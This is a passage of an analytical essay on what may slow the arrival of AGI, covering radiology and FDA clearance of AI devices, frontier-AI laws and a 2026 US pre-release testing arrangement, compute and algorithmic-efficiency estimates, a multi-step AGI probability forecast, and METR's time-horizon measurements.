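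They didn't. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Mayo Clinic, which develops its own AI tools, increased its radiology staff by 55% in the nine years after the forecast, to more than 400. A young doctor writing in *The New Republic* knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, so the forecast may even have made radiologists scarcer.

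Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### How a scan-reading program gets cleared

Most medical AI avoids the premarket approval that an artificial heart needs. It goes through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law:

1. The company states what the program is for, such as flagging possible bleeding on a CT scan of the head.
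2. It names a "predicate", a similar product already legally on the market.
3. It tests the program, usually on stored scans for which doctors have established the right answer. Sometimes it also compares radiologists working with and without the program.
4. The FDA decides whether the new product is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. It aims to do so within 90 days, not counting time the company spends answering questions.
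5. A later change that could significantly affect safety or accuracy needs a new clearance, unless the FDA has agreed to a plan for such changes in advance.

A low- or moderate-risk product with no predicate can go through a longer review called De Novo. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's list, or 96%, had come through 510(k).

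The FDA authorised ten AI devices in the ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024, or nearly five a week. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology. That is about 1,230 radiology products, up from the 1,039 that Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports for the FDA's December 2025 update.

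The process does favour products that resemble earlier ones. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth was concentrated in image-rich specialties, while many others that treat large numbers of patients had few products. Part of the reason must be that hospitals already store millions of digital scans that developers can use for training. But a product unlike any existing one also faces a slower review, and AGI would be such a product.

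### Two studies of what the software can do

The best evidence that AI improves the reading of scans comes from a Swedish trial, whose full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

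The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

It was 80.5% with AI (338 ÷ (338 + 82)) and 73.8% without AI (262 ÷ (262 + 93)). The AI group had no more false alarms than the other group. Interim results had already shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

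The improvement in sensitivity may be smaller than it looks. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Doctors also found 65 more cancers in the AI group (420 against 355), though the two groups were nearly the same size and the women in the AI group were presumably no more ill. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at a later screening, and a few may have grown too slowly ever to do harm. If we count the AI group's 82 interval cancers as misses out of the other group's total of 355, the sensitivity is about 77%. That is still better than two radiologists achieved, with a little over half the reading.

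Radiologists still read every image in the AI group. The trial therefore showed that a program and a radiologist together can beat two radiologists, which falls short of Hinton's forecast.

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, Microsoft AI tested a broader skill by comparing its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both the system and the physicians started with only part of the record and, as in medical practice, had to ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis.

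| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The lead shrinks from 47 percentage points to 33 on the more ordinary cases. The hard cases also put generalists at a disadvantage, because in a hospital they would have called in a specialist. A simulated patient also doesn't forget symptoms, refuse a test or get worse while waiting. But diagnosing from a conversation and a series of tests is much closer to a doctor's general reasoning than finding a spot on a mammogram is, and a system that is right more than twice as often as physicians on hard cases has a real capability. Microsoft did not need the FDA's permission to build the system or test it on simulated patients, but it would need permission to sell the system for diagnosing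 real ones.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Regulation prevents some replacement. The FDA has cleared most radiology programs only to assist a doctor with one task, so a hospital could not use them to replace its radiologists. A separate federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. However, regulation cannot explain why the number of radiologists did not fall when hospitals were free to buy some 1,200 cleared products. The program in the Swedish trial was also already on sale in Europe before the trial began. Strong evidence was slow to arrive because researchers had to enroll 106,000 women and follow them for two years.

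Payment caused a delay that is easier to date. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program now called LumineticsCore, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor looking at the image. American clinics had no specific billing code for such tests until 2021, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, set no national price until 2022, about four years after the authorisation. For most radiology software, insurers pay the radiologist's usual fee and nothing extra for the program, so the hospital has to cover its cost through time saved.

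Liability pushes in the same direction. A radiologist who signs a report is legally responsible for it, and a hospital that let software work alone would need someone else to accept that risk. The maker of LumineticsCore has accepted it for one disease, but a company that promised to find any problem on any scan would take on much more.

The largest cause is probably that radiologists do more than read scans. They also advise surgeons, talk to patients, write reports and interpret findings in the light of a patient's medical history. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who uses a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, but growing demand can absorb savings of that size. Suppose reading takes half of a radiologist's time and software cuts reading time by 44%. The department then needs 22% fewer hours for the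 same number of scans, and a 28% increase in scans cancels the saving (1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.28). CNN's experts attribute the rising demand to an ageing population and the wider use of imaging in diagnosis.

So radiology is weak evidence that approval holds AI back. It is better evidence that a forecaster can be roughly right about one skill and badly wrong about an occupation. A sceptic can fairly use it against anyone who predicts lost jobs from a high score. It is a weaker argument against AGI, which by definition would also write the reports and advise the surgeons.

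### What frontier-AI laws require

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under different laws. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

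California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses and their assessment of its risks. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not let officials block a model's release, even if the report worries them.

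New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that large developers can already register with the state. Registration only slightly resembles a licence, because the state collects information about the company and does not judge the model. An earlier version of the act came closer to an approval requirement. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would still have been the first to judge that risk.

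Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a model, but the developer does not need its approval before releasing one.

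| Law | When the duties apply | Incident reports | Permission before training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Required | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Without undue delay | No |

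China is the main exception. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Officials test the model before they accept the filing, so in practice these services need government approval. The rule is largely about political content, and it exempts models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading AI developers, have kept producing strong models under it.

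### Washington's informal gate

In June 2026, the United States introduced something close to an approval step for frontier AI models without passing a new law. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

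Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, wherever they were, could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The legal basis was doubtful because export law covers the release of a technology, and someone who types a question into Fable sees only an answer, never the model's code or internal numbers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

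On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as the start of a system that is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. But a White House official told CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

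Both descriptions are partly right. No American statute requires approval, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing a permit requirement without a statute. But a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product for 18 days has good reason to wait when officials ask. The arrangement lacks much of what makes the FDA's approval process predictable, including a public standard. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had still not published the framework it finalised in August.

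Later agreements have stayed voluntary. In September, six companies accepted a White House plan for independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

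### Creating a capability and using it

These delays were short and would stay short even if they became routine. GPT-5.6's broad launch came after a 12-day wait. A fixed 30-day wait would postpone every release by a month but need not slow progress, because the developer could train the next model in the meantime and use the new one inside the company. Heart engineers could not move on to the next design while they waited, because they needed permission to run the test from which they would learn what to build.

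The main difference between AI and the regulated technologies people often compare it with is that few rules stop a company from creating an AI capability, though many govern its use. A model that can diagnose illness still needs the FDA's authorisation before its maker can sell it for diagnosis. A model that can draft a legal argument can't represent a client in court, because American states reserve that work for licensed lawyers. California requires permits for driverless cars. Such rules could delay the wide use of AGI for years, profession by profession, without changing when a laboratory first builds it.

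Requiring approval before a product can be used can still slow research by cutting off income or preventing tests. But AI developers already earn large sums from programming and office work, where customers usually don't need permission to use a model.

### From reporting to permission

A reporting law could become an approval requirement with few changes. SB 53 already makes developers publish a report by the day they release a model. If the law required them to submit the report earlier, and barred release until an agency accepted it, the report would become an application for approval. The agency would also need a standard to judge by, staff able to test the model, and the power to refuse. Without a deadline for the agency's decision, a long delay could have the same effect as a ban.

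Congress is considering such powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals that would all let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version, which the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarises, combines public reports with checks by independent verifiers whom the government licenses, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.
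- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it a gate in the full sense.
- The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside the companies, before internal use as well as public release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

Of these, only the SAFE AI Act, the one bill with bipartisan support, would directly control the step from one model to the next. MONITOR could let a company use an unapproved model for its own research. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had also worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

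If models become more dangerous, developers will probably have to pass some kind of government check before releasing them. American approval laws have tended to follow disasters. Congress required safety reviews of new drugs in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and gave the FDA its power over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive implant had injured thousands of women. With AI, officials acted before a comparable disaster. An administration that opposed licensing was restricting models within about two months of Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

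A strong licensing law would face several obstacles. The president would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override a veto. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal. It could also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in July 2027, most of its controls would begin in January 2029, after the date by which Legg gives minimal AGI an even chance of existing.

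## Data centres: how far AI depends on hardware

Laws in California and the European Union classify AI models by how many computing operations were used to train them. Lawmakers can use that measure because each operation happens on a physical chip, which someone has to make, house and power. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, but needs chips to run each copy and many more to train the original.

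### What training and running a model take

A large AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts pieces of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming jobs, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages consist mainly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions.

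Take a training run of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run might make use of 40% of that:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

Fifty thousand H100 chips would take 58 days to complete the run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the power for one H100 at about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the run would draw 70 megawatts. At $2.50 per chip-hour, their price for a very large buyer, it would cost about $174 million.

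Memory is a separate constraint. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the active parameters again for each token. Companies process many users' requests together so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them.

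In 2026 memory is scarce enough to affect people who never use AI. Android Authority reported in December that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. AI companies can outbid phone makers for now, so the shortage mainly means they pay more for memory.

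A data centre can be set up quickly. In 2024 Musk's xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. The industries that supply data centres take longer to add capacity. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. By 2025 the largest makers of gas turbines were taking orders for delivery near the end of the decade, which helps to explain the demand for Boom's turbines. New chips also take time to install in quantity. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Nesov expects that an Nvidia system announced for 2027 will not be mostly in place until 2029.

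Money does not always overcome these limits. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Chinese companies still produce strong models, which suggests that good methods can make up for some of the missing hardware.

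### How much better methods save

Anthropic's chief science officer recently gave the strongest evidence that methods matter more than the size of a training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

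backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this measure to AlexNet, a program that transformed image recognition in 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the computation, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

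Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a broader estimate. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then assumed that a model's position on it depends on training compute and on the quality of its methods:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The two are hard to separate, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues dealt with this in two steps:

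1. They took three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family the methods are the same and only the compute differs, so the slope gives k. The average was 0.168.
2. With k known, they worked out b for the other models. Among the most capable models at each date, it rose by 0.297 a year.

A year of improvements in methods therefore raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

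The estimate is imprecise because k comes from only twelve models. The oldest family implies a fivefold yearly gain and the newest a twentyfold one. Including statistical error widens the range to between no gain and a fiftyfold one. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion at every scale, which matters a great deal if hardware stops growing.

"Algorithmic" is a loose label too. Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because some of the reduction in computation comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

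### Why chips still matter

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data. The finished model's training run is a small part of the total cost. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. At $174 million, a training run of 10^26 operations would take less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but it also pays for the experiments researchers use to find out which methods work.

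Erdil's case for later dates rests largely on this dependence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he and the economist Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI's major new abilities had come with vast increases in compute, and that such increases cannot continue for long before reaching limits on energy, chip production and money. Methods also improved over the same years, but researchers had more hardware to test them on, so we can't tell whether new ideas would have kept coming without it. They compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, since the Industrial Revolution also needed many other things to change at once.

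The time experiments take could limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose half of a research project's time goes on thinking and half on waiting for experiments to run. AI that made the thinking instantaneous would only double the project's speed. If experiments took 90% of the time, the project would go only 11% faster.

Erdil had earlier studied how methods depend on scale in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), written with Besiroglu. The paper found that estimates of the yearly gain from better methods can vary about tenfold with the level of performance chosen for the comparison. An old method can reach an easy target with only a little more compute than a new one, but it may need an impractical amount to reach a hard target, so the new method's advantage looks much larger there. The paper also suggests that newer designs gain by dividing their work well among many chips.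 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that its advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale.

History gives Erdil some support. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* dates many of AI's founding ideas to the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody had the resources to carry them out. Patel and Han's experiment also fits. If their two gains multiply, methods and data together improved about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year, well short of the sixfold estimate. Their largest models used only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so a method that pays off at large scale would hardly show. (They also left out reinforcement learning and anything companies keep secret, so scale may explain only part of the gap.)

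The opposing view is that software could improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips, once AI systems do the research. For Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the dispute turns on whether the most important advances reveal their worth in small, cheap experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the usual test:

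r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement enables enough research to produce a larger one, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, so progress slows.

Davidson accepts that growing compute has inflated past estimates of r, but thinks the bias is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. To measure the gain without extra hardware, the company should test the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the gain is 2.5 times.

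That correction lowers r by about a quarter (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.76). An r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, but an r of 1.3 would fall to about 1, the value the whole argument depends on. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparison at fixed scale, which would do more to settle the question than further debate.

A recent acceleration in OpenAI's progress is hard to interpret for the same reason. The company has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Either better methods or larger training runs could explain the change.

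### Ten steps to less than 1%

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a forecast that covered hardware, software and politics. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour, at large scale. They listed ten things that must happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
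|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
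| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.40%.

The running-cost step lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. At 10^15 useful operations a second per H100, one artificial worker would need between 100,000 and a million chips and cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They think the cost must fall about 100,000-fold to leave room for training and robots, and they expect better chips to reduce it only 10- to 100-fold. Electricity looks even worse, because a hundred million such workers would use about 10^17 watts, comparable to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If AGI needs that much computation, hardware is a barrier in the full sense.

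Present models do useful work with far less computation than the estimates for the brain. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. At roughly two operations per parameter, producing 50 tokens a second would take about 4.5 × 10^13 operations a second, some two million times fewer than the lower estimate for the brain. Prices are also low enough. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million tokens of output when Anthropic released it in November 2025. An hour of output at 50 tokens a second is 180,000 tokens, which would cost $4.50, plus a charge for the text the model reads. That model was not AGI, and AGI may need a larger model, longer reasoning or several copies working together. Even so, 60% now looks more reasonable than 16%.

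The software steps also seem more likely now. The paper gave the slow progress of self-driving cars as one reason to doubt the algorithms, but Waymo's expansion has since weakened that argument. It also doubted that AI could learn quickly enough, because many skills come from practice in sequence. In its example, a computer that improves a soufflé after each attempt can't bake a hundred in a row any faster than a human chef. The paper suggested simulated practice as one way round this, and developers have since adopted it on a large scale. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index against 127 for GPT-4o, although the two had almost the same pretraining loss. Most of that gain must have come from practice after pretraining. Such practice works best where a program can check the result,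 and models still learn poorly on the job, so neither software step is certain. The calculations below use probabilities of 85% for algorithms and 75% for learning.

| Change to the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms 85%, learning 75%, running costs 60% | 4.0% |
| The same, with chips and power at 80% | 6.9% |
| The same again, without robots | 11.5% |
| Algorithms, learning and running costs all certain, other steps as published | 10.4% |
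| All five technical steps certain | 38% |

If the estimate for running costs changes, the estimate for the chips-and-power step has to change too, because an AGI that needs less computation also needs fewer factories and power stations. Leaving out robots brings the target closer to AGI defined by cognitive work. With both changes, the result is nearly thirty times the published one.

Long chains of this kind tend to produce low estimates whatever the subject. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and ten at 80% to 11%. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and put his overall chance at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. People who estimate each stage separately often forget that a candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than they thought,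 and they can overlook other routes to the same result.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the objection and admit that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that they adjusted the probabilities for success at earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also adjust some odds downward, because they think AGI would make war and strict regulation more likely.

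This is a fair defence of the method but not of the answer, which depended heavily on a guess about the brain that present models have made doubtful. The five political and economic steps together imply a 62% chance that something derails transformative AGI until after 2043, even if every technical step succeeds. That may be too high. A war over Taiwan could cause such a delay, because most advanced AI chips come from there, but many rules and recessions would delay AGI by only a few years, and some would delay its use without delaying its arrival.

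### A barrier or a limit on speed

A company with enough money can pay more for memory, generate its own power and take chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves room to take more. Hardware is therefore better described as a limit on how fast AI advances than as a barrier to AGI, provided that AGI needs far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain.

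At the present rate of growth, spending can ease the hardware limit for only a few more years. Anthropic's spending on compute is running at about $40 billion a year and quadrupling annually. If that continued, it would reach $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029, about 8% of the American economy. Unless AI is earning trillions by then, spending growth will have to slow. Even if it didn't, chip factories would struggle to keep up.

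How much this would delay AGI depends on whether Erdil is right about methods. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add another factor of six, for a combined factor of 24. When spending levels off, compute grows only as chips improve, by about 27% a year on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures. If methods still improve sixfold, the combined factor is 7.6, and on Ho and colleagues' logarithmic scale capability rises at 64% of the earlier pace. If methods improve only twofold because researchers can no longer run ever larger experiments, the pace drops to 29% of what it was. Progress that would have taken five years would take about eight years in the first case and 17 in the second.

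## Language models: what steady benchmark progress predicts

Projections of how fast AI will advance, with or without more chips, depend on a measure of its progress so far. Benchmark scores have risen, but how much this tells us about AGI depends on what the tests measure and how well rising numbers in other fields have predicted a technology's arrival.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks give the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which is hard to relate to ordinary work. The evaluation group METR uses human time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

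1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to pick out a particular kind of file from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length.
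3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and β measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, the step from one minute to two counts the same as the step from one hour to two.

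Kwa and colleagues found that the longest tasks a model could do with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour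 maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The human times come from people who, like freelance contractors, are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a few of METR's own programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, two hours of benchmark work might correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced insider's time.

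### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

The time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR later enlarged its set of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the doubling times on the larger set for the whole period and for the years since 2023. The most recent figure is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

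| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to 2025, enlarged set | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR's update of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. The November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

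The success curve also links time horizons to the nines of reliability that held back self-driving cars. With β at 0.86, cutting the failure rate on a given task from 10% to 1% means the horizon must grow about 16-fold, or four doublings. That takes a little over 14 months at the November pace and 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months. Karpathy's team at Tesla needed 20 to 30 months for each nine. The comparison is loose because, as METR (2026) pointed out in January, the curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the highest success rates separately.

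Measurement has become harder as the models have improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to test the model, and for many of those the time a human would need was estimated rather than measured. In May 2026 METR began warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and that models remain weaker at the judgement tasks than at coding.

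The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

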